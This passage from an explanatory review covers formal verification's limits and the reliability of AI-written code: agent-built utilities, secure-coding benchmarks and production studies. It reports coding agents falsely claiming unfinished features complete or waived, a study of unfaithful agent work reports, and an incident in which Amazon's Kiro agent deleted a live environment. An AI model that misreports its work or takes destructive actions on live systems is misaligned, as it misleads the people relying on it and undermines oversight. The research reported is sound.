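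The list of assumptions behind seL4's proofs is public and fairly short. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. A later proof removed the need to trust the compiler. The main proofs still apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and no proof about software can help if the chip is faulty. Many other verified systems have a gap between the formal specification and what people want. Engineers building a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport in Paris used machine-checked proofs to connect the code to the B model, but compared the model with the written requirements by hand.

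### Who checks the proofs?

Some computer scientists doubted from the start that program proofs deserved confidence. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1977), DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, refereed it, discussed it, found other versions and used the result in their own work, not because somebody has written out a long chain of deductions. Proofs that skip this process are often wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and another mathematician found the flaw only eleven years later.

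DeMillo and colleagues thought that nobody would do the same for programs. A proof about a payroll system, they said, is long, tedious and useless for anything else, so mathematicians will not discuss it. Computers would not help much. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. They argued that if people and machines wrote the proof together, the people would still make mistakes that no community would catch.

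DeMillo's group imagined a proof with about 67 lines for each line of code. The first seL4 proof has about 27, so they were not far off about the length, but they were wrong to assume that a long, dull proof must be untrustworthy. A proof checker examines every step and rejects any that does not follow. People then need to trust only the checker, and Klein and colleagues say that an independent one would take a few hundred lines of code. A popular checker also gets the kind of scrutiny that DeMillo's group wanted, because many people use it for unrelated proofs and would notice if it accepted nonsense. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites CompCert against their prediction, since its proof did increase confidence in both the compiler and the programs it translates.

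Their argument about specifications has held up better. A program's purpose is informal and often unstated, so no proof can show that a specification captures it. Their example was the payroll of the French national railway, where each employee had more than 3,000 pay rates, depending on factors such as how long a train had been travelling uphill. Two decades later, French engineers formally verified software that drives trains. "No two trains on the same section of track" is much easier to state precisely than thousands of pay rules, and everyone agrees with it. People still have to read specifications, and one of the practitioners whom Brugger's team interviewed found them harder to understand than code.

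### The verified share of software

Nobody has counted all the world's verified software, but a rough estimate is possible. Huang and colleagues identified just over 30 verified systems in use. The sizes they list add up to about 2.6 million lines. Nearly a million of these belong to Quark, an experimental web browser whose proof covers only a small central part. Without Quark, the total is 1.6 million lines, about 4% the size of the Linux kernel.

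The list omits secret projects, most metro lines and some newer systems such as Amazon's engine. Suppose the true total is ten times the listed one, or 16 million lines. If all other software in use amounted to only 100 programs the size of Linux, or 4 billion lines, the verified share would be 0.4%. There is surely much more software than that, so the share is probably smaller. But verified code is used more than this share suggests, because people tend to verify code that runs very often, such as a browser's encryption routines.

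### Why so little?

Proof has been expensive compared with ordinary programming. One of seL4's developers put the kernel's cost at just under $400 a line, excluding one-off investments in tools (microkerneldude, 2016, *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*). A similar unverified kernel had cost a half to a third as much. Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 a line, more than twice seL4's cost, as a rule of thumb for certifying highly secure software by traditional methods. But most software is developed with far less care, so its makers would compare the cost of proof with that of ordinary programming.

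Heiser says that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a program of 40 million lines, about 4,000 times the size of seL4, would need 4,000² times the effort. At 11 person-years for seL4, that is 176 million person-years. If engineers could divide the program into 4,000 independent parts, the total would fall to 44,000 person-years, but real programs can rarely be divided this way.

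Formally verified software needs more proof work whenever its requirements change. seL4's developers took a day to design and write one simple new function, and less than a week to update the proof. A different change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions that much of the proof depended on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Few companies could accept such delays in a product they revise every week. Metro software is better suited to formal verification because the rules for keeping trains apart hardly change, and manufacturers can reuse most of the models on the next line.

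Practitioners give similar reasons. Of the 29 interviewed for Brugger's study, 22 said that whether proof is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is. Nineteen raised concerns about the expertise required, 12 raised the upkeep of proofs, and 11 said that verification needs well-defined requirements. One called it "ridiculously expensive". The interviewees were probably more enthusiastic about verification than programmers in general, because the researchers recruited mainly through professional contacts and more than half of the interviewees helped to develop the tools they used. The study cannot show how many programmers use proofs.

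Software makers also had little reason to pay for verification. Hoare had expected fatal accidents and lawsuits to persuade them eventually, but managers responded to failures by testing more. Users bore most of the cost of errors, in small and frequent amounts. The industry finally became interested because of attacks by hackers, who exploit defects that no reasonable amount of testing would find. Lecomte and colleagues add that, in their experience, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer demands it, or when the method makes some job at least ten times faster. One such job was checking the data that describe a railway's track and signals. People had needed more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, but a computer could do it in minutes once somebody had written the rules in logic.

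By 2025, eight of Brugger's interviewees were looking to AI to write specifications and proofs. Language models have since made proofs far easier to produce. But even before that, the hardest part of some projects was deciding exactly what the program should do.

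## How reliable are whole programs written by AI agents?

A coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps. When an experienced programmer supervises them, agents can write C programs that crash or hang on random input less often than human-written versions of the same programs. This result comes from only ten programs, and the agents also reported unfinished features as complete. Agents given only a bare request usually produce working code, but much of it has security holes. The evidence covers defects found in testing, so it doesn't show how often the programs fail in use.

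In 2022 Pearce and colleagues reported that about 40% of the code they got from GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, contained vulnerabilities. A year later Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than programmers without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### Ten utilities rebuilt from their manuals

Those early studies tested short pieces of code. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, tested whole programs. They had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities in C from the published manuals. The agents could use public test suites, but they could not run the original programs or read their source code. The work went through five stages:

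1. Agents turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests.
2. They wrote a design, which a separate agent criticised, and referred unclear points in the manual to a human operator.
3. They wrote the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and repairing whatever failed.
4. An agent that had not written the code compared the program with the manual and sent it back if anything was missing or wrong.
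5. Another new agent looked for security flaws, with the help of static analysis and tools that detect memory errors in a running program. Audits and repairs continued until it reported only minor flaws, up to a limit of 20 audits.

The researchers did not let the agents fuzz their own programs, because they were saving it for the final comparison. They then fuzzed the human and AI versions with two tools. An updated version of the original Wisconsin fuzzer supplied 4,280 random inputs with random command-line options. A newer tool, AFL++, starts from sensible inputs, changes them at random and keeps the changed versions that make the program run new parts of its code.

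| Program | What it does | Lines, human version | Lines, AI version | Failures, human version | Failures, AI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | prints files | 1,583 | 439 | 0 | 0 |
| dash | runs typed commands | 10,416 | 12,662 | 2 | 0 |
| dc | calculates | 2,809 | 2,572 | 1 | 1 |
| grep | searches text | 8,089 | 4,428 | 1 | 1 |
| less | shows text a page at a time | 17,517 | 19,582 | 3 | 0 |
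| make | builds software from source code | 15,158 | 14,378 | 1 | 0 |
| ptx | makes an index of words | 3,123 | 1,582 | 2 | 2 |
| strings | finds readable text in any file | 991 | 889 | 0 | 0 |
| tac | prints lines in reverse order | 2,140 | 412 | 2 | 0 |
| tnftp | transfers files | 9,752 | 9,026 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | | 71,578 | 65,970 | 19 | 5 |

The researchers traced every crash and hang to the line of code responsible, and counted it once however many inputs triggered it. The 24 failures are therefore really counts of defects. A defect in a library that both versions use counts once for each version. Sorting the published descriptions by cause makes the gap wider:

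| Cause | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in a shared library | 6 | 3 |
| Endless calculation, the same in both versions of dc | 1 | 1 |
| Other defect in the program's own code | 12 | 1 |

The library defects were in code for matching text patterns and for editing typed commands. Miller's group had already reported one of them in 2022. In dc, a few random characters can form a command to raise one huge number to the power of another, and both versions attempt the calculation.

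Many of the twelve defects in the human versions were familiar C mistakes. For example, dash used a negative number as a position in a table, and tnftp stored a number too large for its variable. The human version of make crashed when a definition referred to itself indirectly, whereas the AI version limited how deeply definitions could nest.

The one remaining AI defect was a slow algorithm in ptx. The program ran for more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks, although the agents had instructions to avoid inefficient algorithms.

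Shafique and colleagues concluded that AI-written code was more likely to hang, but the AI versions had three hangs and the human versions had four. Hangs made up a larger share of the AI versions' failures, three of five compared with four of nineteen, mostly because the AI versions crashed so rarely.

### How much ten programs can show

The human version had more failures in five of the programs, and the two versions tied in the other five. If each version were equally likely to do better, all five differences would favour the same side with a probability of

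2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16.

That is suggestive, but ten programs are too few to be conclusive, and one program, tnftp, accounts for seven of the nineteen human failures.

Some of the AI versions' robustness came from supporting fewer features or inputs. The AI version of dash avoided one crash because it does not support the odd construction that caused it, and reports a syntax error instead. The AI version of tnftp avoided a library crash because its prompt handles only plain English characters and silently discards accented letters, which the human version accepts.

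The AI programs also went through far more checking in this study than the human ones. The AI version of make had fourteen security audits. If agents had audited and repaired the human code in the same way, they might have removed many of those twelve defects too, just as AI models helped remove defects from Firefox. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of having AI write the code from the benefit of having AI check it.

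Memorisation is another concern, because Claude Opus 4.8 may well have seen the source code of these utilities in training. The researchers noticed no obvious similarity between the two versions, but a model could remember how such programs work without copying them. Some models have also reproduced published code from memory with its vulnerabilities intact (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*). Whether memory helped or harmed, the results for these utilities may not carry over to a new kind of program with no manual, test suite or earlier version.

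Finally, fuzz testing cannot detect wrong answers. An AI version of ptx that left out every tenth word would have passed. One remedy is to give the original and the rewrite the same random input and compare their output. *Rust Coreutils* (Ledru, Tardieu and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes how programmers did this for a rewrite of about 100 utilities in Rust, mostly before AI agents could have done such work. The comparison revealed differences in how the two versions handled time zones, which the existing test suites had missed. Even so, when the Linux distribution Ubuntu adopted the rewrite in late 2025, some automatic upgrades failed because the new program for printing the date behaved differently from the original.

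### Tests that passed on unfinished programs

The AI version of make passed all the tests the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 audits against the manual, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Adding the missing features took about another week. Fuzzing might never have exposed the problem, because a program that rejects nearly every job has few chances to crash.

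The program `less` accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Four audits and the test suite failed to catch this. The suite's 99.7% pass rate (1,217 of 1,221 tests) was poor evidence that the options worked, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives three reasons to distrust tests written by the agent that wrote the code. The agent may adjust the code to suit the tests, as Hoare feared programmers would. It may misread the specification and build the same mistake into both, so that the library program and its test both give February 28 days every year. Or it may understand the specification correctly but test only the cases it thought of.

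Sion and April's experiment was mainly about untested cases. They put 46 faults into three working programs and compared two sets of tests. Tests from a fresh verifier, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, caught more of the faults than the first agent's own tests did. Using another company's model as the verifier brought no further gain. The fresh verifier occasionally got the expected answer wrong, so someone still had to check the faults it reported.

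Asking agents to write more tests may not help. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which agents told to write more tests did no better than agents told to write fewer. Many of the tests displayed results for the agent to look at but did not check them against an expected value.

A better approach is to break the program on purpose and check whether the tests fail. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) recreated particular failures and confirmed that the corresponding tests failed. For `less`, this would have meant disabling an option and rerunning the tests. Any test that still passed would have been no evidence that the option worked.

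Researchers can also keep their tests hidden from the agent. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read, and asked them to write programs that behaved the same way. In May 2026, none of the nine models fully reproduced any program, and the best passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on only 3% of the programs. Scores have risen sharply since.

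### False reports of completion

The agents that wrote the utilities often called a feature complete when they had written only part of it. They also skipped features, claiming that someone had waived them, though neither the plan nor the operator had. Shafique and colleagues advise treating an agent's claims as hypotheses to check.

Agents often misreport their work in ordinary use too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate analysis of 339 problematic claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a larger study of 20,574 sessions, in which 23% of the episodes of misaligned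 behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

Many of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 genuine tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, the tests did not cover delivery, and the agent had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the person who asked for it had received nothing.

AI can help catch false claims, especially if people tell it how to check. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a report contained any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they had the same model check each claim against the record of the work, using a list of typical misreports, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

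### Scores for code that works and is secure

Results on secure-coding benchmarks are much less favourable than those for the ten utilities. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 105 programming tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. Each task is based on a change in which a human programmer introduced a memory-safety vulnerability while adding a feature. The researchers restored the code as it was just before that change and asked an agent to add the same feature.

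The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of tasks. The 95% interval is wide, from about 17% to 33%, because there were so few tasks. Most failures were unrelated to security, since 53.3% of the solutions did not work properly. About half of the working solutions were also secure. The researchers counted a solution as insecure if a static analyser raised a new alarm, but about half of the alarms they checked by hand were false, so the true share of secure solutions may be slightly higher.

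Newer agents write working code far more often, but their security scores have improved less. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They described what each program should do and left out any mention of security. Six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. (This can't be compared directly with the 23.8%, because the tasks are different.)

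One task called for a Java service to import uploaded files. The model Kimi K3 wrote the service and ran 33 checks of its own. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It let an uploaded file create any kind of object in the program, which an attacker could exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both used a safe setting that prevents this.

The researchers then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, the highest in the study, but more than half of its solutions still failed. Two others gained 16 to 17 percentage points, and the fourth barely changed. The agents could evidently avoid many of these vulnerabilities but had not done so without being asked.

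### Why supervision makes such a difference

The results for the utilities and the benchmarks differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Both benchmarks use only tasks where the original code was vulnerable, so the people who wrote it would score zero for security. A score of 25% therefore does not mean that agents write less secure code than people do. Shafique and colleagues chose utilities they knew well from earlier fuzz studies and compared the agents' versions directly with the human ones.

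The utilities also tested agents on memory safety, which they handle relatively well. Across the six agents in Wu's study, 34% of solutions to memory-safety tasks were working and secure, compared with under 1% for tasks where the danger was revealing private information. A careful programmer checks the length of a name out of habit, but has to be told which customers may see which records. Fuzzing finds many memory errors by making programs crash, but it can miss a program that shows one customer another's records, because that mistake doesn't cause a crash.

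*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) found a similar pattern in single functions written by older models. Static analysis flagged fewer severe memory-safety problems in AI-written C than in human-written C, but more security problems in AI-written Python and Java. The AI functions were about half as long, which may explain some of their advantage in C.

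The process matters too. Shafique's agents worked under written rules for secure coding. They also had many chances to find and fix mistakes, while Wu's agents got one attempt at each task and no feedback from the hidden tests.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens without such feedback. They gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests taken singly. If mistakes were independent and nobody repaired them, the chance of getting through a whole chain would be

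0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The agents completed 39% of chains without a mistake, and 51% if chains whose mistakes were later repaired are included. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the utilities, were 27.5% and 39.2%. Agents usually declared a request done once their own tests passed. If those tests had missed a mistake, the next request was about twice as likely to fail.

Agents built on AI-written code that had passed the hidden tests nearly as well as on human code, with a difference of at most four percentage points. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. Even this little feedback raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%, though the repairs also broke some working features.

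Other agents were poor substitutes for this outside check. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to accept or reject a finished piece of code, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The audits of the utilities were more useful, probably because the agents ran the programs, looked for specific defects and could correct one another in later rounds. In one round on grep, for example, an auditor misread the manual and had a correct feature changed, and the next auditor changed it back.

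Even so, twenty such rounds did not reveal that make was unfinished. The researchers found out because they could try it on the many existing programs that any working version of make should be able to build. Someone who asks an agent for an entirely new program has no such collection to try it on, and will have to work out what a demanding test would be.

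## How does AI-written code fare in working projects?

Programmers seem to fix AI-written code somewhat more often than human-written code after it enters a working project, though not every study finds this. How often they withdraw it varies by tool. At Google, which keeps unusually precise records, AI-written changes also need more work from reviewers. These studies count fixes, withdrawals or warnings, and none measures how often the finished software fails in use.

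People in working projects also choose which jobs to give to AI, unlike the researchers who had agents rebuild ten utilities. Differences between AI-written and human-written code may therefore come from the jobs or from the people who use AI most.

### Google's records

Of Google's new code with a known source, AI wrote 29% in April 2025 and 69% in March 2026. These figures come from *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 3.52 million changes that the company's engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. AI-written code here includes everything from automatic completion of a line to the work of agents. Google's tools log whether each byte of new code (roughly, each character) came from an AI feature or from a person. The researchers carried these labels through to the version that engineers submitted,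 so a line that somebody partly rewrote counts as partly AI-written.

The comparison of quality covers only C++.

| Measure | AI-written changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Blocking comments from reviewers | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time until merged | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times |
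| Revert rate | about 0.9 times |

A blocking comment is one that the author must resolve before submitting the change. A build fails when the tools cannot turn the changed code into a working program. Sanitizers check a program while it runs and report errors such as reading memory it shouldn't.

Tran and colleagues infer that reviewers and automatic checks catch the worst faults, so the burden of AI-written code comes more from upkeep and computing than from breakdowns. The low revert rate fits that explanation but also fits others. Engineers may give AI the less risky jobs, or they may repair a faulty AI-written change when they would have reverted a colleague's. They also can't revert a change for a fault that nobody has noticed.

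The ratios are unadjusted, which means that they make no allowance for differences between the changes. One obvious difference is size. The median AI-written change affected 89 lines, and the median human-written one 33. Suppose that every line, whoever wrote it, has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the build. The chance that a change of n lines breaks it is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 3.2% for 33 lines and 8.5% for 89. Size alone would make the larger change fail 2.6 times as often, but Google observed a ratio of only 1.3. AI-written C++ may therefore have broken builds less often per line. This is a crude calculation, because medians say little about the largest changes and some builds fail for reasons unrelated to length. Reviewers have to deal with the extra comments in any case, whether or not size explains them.

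Google's static analysis gives a fairer comparison because it counts warnings per thousand lines. AI-written code had 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety, but 23% more about wasted computing resources. In operation, the compute used by functions written mostly by AI grew by 31% over the year, compared with 25% for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew by 36% and 25% respectively. One likely reason for the waste is that AI tended to write its own loops where engineers would have called Google's optimised libraries.

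Google employees wrote the paper, and Google sells AI coding tools. They attribute the weaknesses largely to early default settings and to prompts that gave the models too little context. Their evidence is an experiment with 50 functions in which specific feedback reduced efficiency warnings by 11%, a small improvement to support such a broad conclusion. The unfavourable results are more credible because they go against Google's interest, but the data are private, so outsiders cannot check any of the figures. The averages also mix older models with much newer ones.

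### Separating the tool from its users

People who adopt AI early often differ from their colleagues before they start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, reports that early adopters were completing far more changes than their colleagues before they used AI. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, that difference would have looked like an effect of the tool.

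Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, dealt with this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among people who adopt a tool with the change among people who do not. They analysed development logs from a large Chinese car maker that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. These invented figures show the calculation.

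| Defects per thousand lines | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Others | 5.0 | 4.2 | −0.8 |

The adopters had fewer defects than the others throughout, and their defect rate fell by 0.5 per thousand lines. But the others' rate fell by 0.8 without the tool, so the estimated effect of the tool is −0.5 − (−0.8) = +0.3 defects per thousand lines. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. If managers moved the adopters to harder projects when they started using it, the estimate would be too high.

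At the car maker, adopting the assistant brought no statistically significant fall in defect density, and the defects were more severe. Use of code completion was associated with fewer defects per line and use of the chat feature with more, but severity was higher in both cases.

The average severity of defects can rise without any increase in the number of severe ones. Suppose a program has 100 defects, of which 10 are severe, and code completion prevents 30 of the minor ones. The program still has 10 severe defects, but they now make up 14% of the total instead of 10%. This could explain the result for code completion but not the one for chat, where the number of defects also rose. The chat result may instead reflect programmers using chat for their hardest problems, since difficult code tends to have more defects whoever writes it.

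### Repairs after merging

On GitHub, programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the main code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one within 30 days. They used a language model to judge whether each candidate fixed the earlier change, and checked samples of its judgments by hand. Fixes followed 74 of 2,012 AI-written pull requests (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human-written ones (2.3%). The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones in the same repositories (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

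Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories. People and agents altered or deleted AI-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but at any given time after merging, an AI-written line was about 1.5 times as likely to be changed by a bug fix. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of AI-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

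Other researchers found less difference between AI-written and human-written code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the idea that AI-written code is disposable, meaning that it is merged quickly and soon rewritten. In 215 repositories, AI-written lines did not change sooner than human-written ones. They lasted longer when every pull request was given equal weight, but the difference was not statistically significant when every line was given equal weight.

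Their example shows why weighting matters. One of 100 pull requests adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. Both figures are correct, but the 91% mostly reflects one enormous change, while the 1% reflects what happens to a typical pull request.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same team analysed its data in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervise closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in most of these analyses. For Devin, an agent designed to work more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. A common error is to treat lines in the same repository as independent, although a single clean-up can change thousands of them at once. With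 that assumption, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code, but only 3 did without it, no more than chance would produce.

The team also reran Xia and Miller's design and found that the higher rate of corrections depended on how changes were classified. Keyword rules matched human judgments poorly, while language models matched them about as well as the judges agreed with each other. Xia and Miller had used rules first and a language model only for unclear cases. Their own check of 100 changes showed close agreement with a human judge, so the result may still be right, but it needs repeating with a better classifier.

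Two simpler studies point slightly in AI's favour. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, and finds that a slightly smaller share of AI-written pull requests than human-written ones introduced such lines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a survey of 180 million repositories, finds that the last change to a file before a human bug fix was AI-written less often than expected by chance. Both studies identify bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "bug", which is much less reliable than reading the change. The second also assumes that the latest change to a file introduced the bug, although many bugs go unnoticed for years.

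### Fixes and reverts rank the tools differently

Reverts may be a clearer measure than fixes, because a revert cancels a change completely. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared five coding agents with human programmers over the 90 days after merging. He reports a revert rate of 11.5% for human pull requests; some agents had higher rates and others lower. The contrast with the results of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is striking because both studies used data from the same public collection, AIDev.

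| Agent | Fixed within 30 days | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |

Codex has the highest rate of fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. Perhaps programmers who use Codex prefer to fix a change rather than revert it. The two studies also selected somewhat different repositories, and the fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 153 and 63 pull requests, respectively.

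Kraishan's method probably overcounts reverts. It counts later changes that mention a revert in their message and affect the file that the pull request changed most, but in a frequently edited file, such a revert may undo someone else's work. The survey of 180 million repositories used a different method and found a revert rate of 1.1% for Claude Code's changes, about a third lower than the human rate.

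Averages across agents can also mislead. In Kraishan's figures, the five agents' combined revert rate works out to about 7.7%, compared with 11.5% for humans. But Codex wrote three-quarters of the agents' pull requests, and without it the rate is about 13%, higher than the human rate. Many of the Codex pull requests also came from repositories that contributed no human ones, so differences between projects may explain part of its low rate.

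### How researchers know who wrote the code

None of these public studies has logs like Google's. AIDev identifies agents' pull requests mainly by signs such as the account that opened the request or the name of its branch. Xia and Miller looked for an agent's name, email address or signature on each commit. Programmers can leave out such signatures and can edit an agent's work before merging it.

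Rahman's team inspected 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, people and agents had both contributed in 22%, and people had done all the substantive work in 6%. The rest were unclear. Mistaking AI-written code for human work may be more common than the reverse, because code that someone pastes from a chatbot carries no label and so counts as human.

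Both mistakes tend to make the difference between AI-written and human-written code look smaller than it is. Suppose that 4% of AI-written changes and 2% of human-written ones need a fix. If 6% of the changes labelled as AI are really human, and 30% of those labelled as human are really AI, the measured rates will be 3.9% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2. This assumes that mislabelled changes need fixes as often as others of their kind, but someone who hides the use of AI may also check its work less carefully.

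### The burden on reviewers

On GitHub, people review AI-written changes about as often as human-written ones. Based on percentages in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a person took part in reviewing about 30% of AI-written pull requests, compared with 31% of human-written ones in the same repositories. AI tools wrote most of the comments on the AI-written changes. About a quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent, so the number of comments is a poor guide to how carefully anyone read the code.

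Less review may lead to more rework of AI-written code. Xia and Miller found that for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, people and agents changed its AI-written lines about 6% faster relative to its human-written lines. This link was barely statistically significant, and the study counted all changes, including improvements. The six project characteristics in the analysis together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

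A large number of commits before merging is another warning sign. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests within the same repository and allowed for the number of files, those with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix afterwards. Reviewers could use the commit count to decide where to spend their time, although the pattern may simply mean that harder tasks take more commits and need more fixes.

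### What static warnings can show

Static analysis can cover far more code than people can read, so several studies use it in place of observed failures. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran static analysers on 302,600 commits that carried an AI tool's name or signature. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning, and 22.7% of the tracked warnings were still there in the latest version. The study did not compare these commits with human-written code, so neither figure shows that AI-written code is worse. Most of the warnings were minor. About 89% concerned untidy code, such as unused variables, and 6% concerned mistakes that could make a program behave wrongly.

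Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with human code in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched for comments in which programmers credited a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and matched each piece of AI-written code with human code of similar length from the same repository. They took the human code from before the project's first known use of AI, to avoid including unlabelled AI code. The AI-written code had 10.0 warnings per thousand lines and the human code 13.6, but the rates of high-risk warnings were almost identical. However, changes that contained AI-written code needed more follow-up work over the next 90 days and were slightly more likely to need a fix.

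Xia and Miller found the opposite pattern, with AI-written changes introducing 14% more security warnings per line than human-written ones, and 51% more of the most serious kind. The results may differ because the two studies used different analysers and covered different periods and tools, or because programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment are unusually careful. A warning also doesn't necessarily mean the software will fail, since it may be false or concern code that never runs.

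### Figures from vendors

The claim that AI-written code has "1.7 times more issues" comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review and so has an interest in concluding that AI-written code needs more review. According to TechIntelPro, the company analysed 470 pull requests from open-source projects. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company applied the figure to critical and major defects. The figure counts problems in proposed changes, so it doesn't measure how many reached users or caused failures. If the AI-written changes were also larger, as at Google, they could have more issues per change but fewer per line.

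GitClear, which analyses code for companies, reported that programmers were rewriting or reverting a growing share of new lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. That trend covered both human-written and AI-written code, and *Will It Survive?* found no sign that AI-written lines were responsible in the repositories it studied. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes studies, including a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, suggesting that teams using AI release more software but spend longer fixing it after release. Surveys like this can show how programmers experience their work, but they cannot establish a defect rate.

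### Outages at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of an internal Amazon briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the business. The note listed changes made with the help of generative AI as one of several factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of the technology were not yet fully established. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

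That is good evidence that Amazon's managers considered AI-assisted changes a problem, but not that AI-written code fails more often than human code. If AI writes 70% of a company's code and is as reliable as its engineers, AI-written code will still cause about 70% of the outages that come from faulty code. To compare the two, one would need to know how many outages each kind of code caused and how much of each was in use.

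In a separate incident in December 2025, a cost calculator in part of Amazon's cloud business went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to the system, and it deleted and recreated the environment the calculator ran in. The agent caused the failure by acting on a live system, so better code would not have prevented it. Orosz holds the engineers responsible for giving the agent so much freedom, though he says people are still learning what such tools may do.

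Smaller failures in public repositories have clearer causes, because the history records who changed each line. Liu and colleagues describe a case in librealsense, Intel's software for depth-sensing cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number in a test program with a named constant without defining the constant, so the program failed when it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin wrote code that passed an undefined variable, and the error stayed in the code for 42 days. People make such mistakes too, and a static analyser can report them before anyone merges the change.

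### Which results recur

The most consistent finding is that AI-written code needs more correction after merging than human-written code. Studies found this when counting separate repairs, corrected lines and follow-up work over 90 days, although they identified AI authorship in three different ways. The contrary results come mainly from keyword searches and from studies of how long lines last before any kind of change. The evidence still supports only a modest difference, because the uncertainty intervals are wide, unmeasured differences between tasks could explain much of the gap, and most of the code came from models that are now old.

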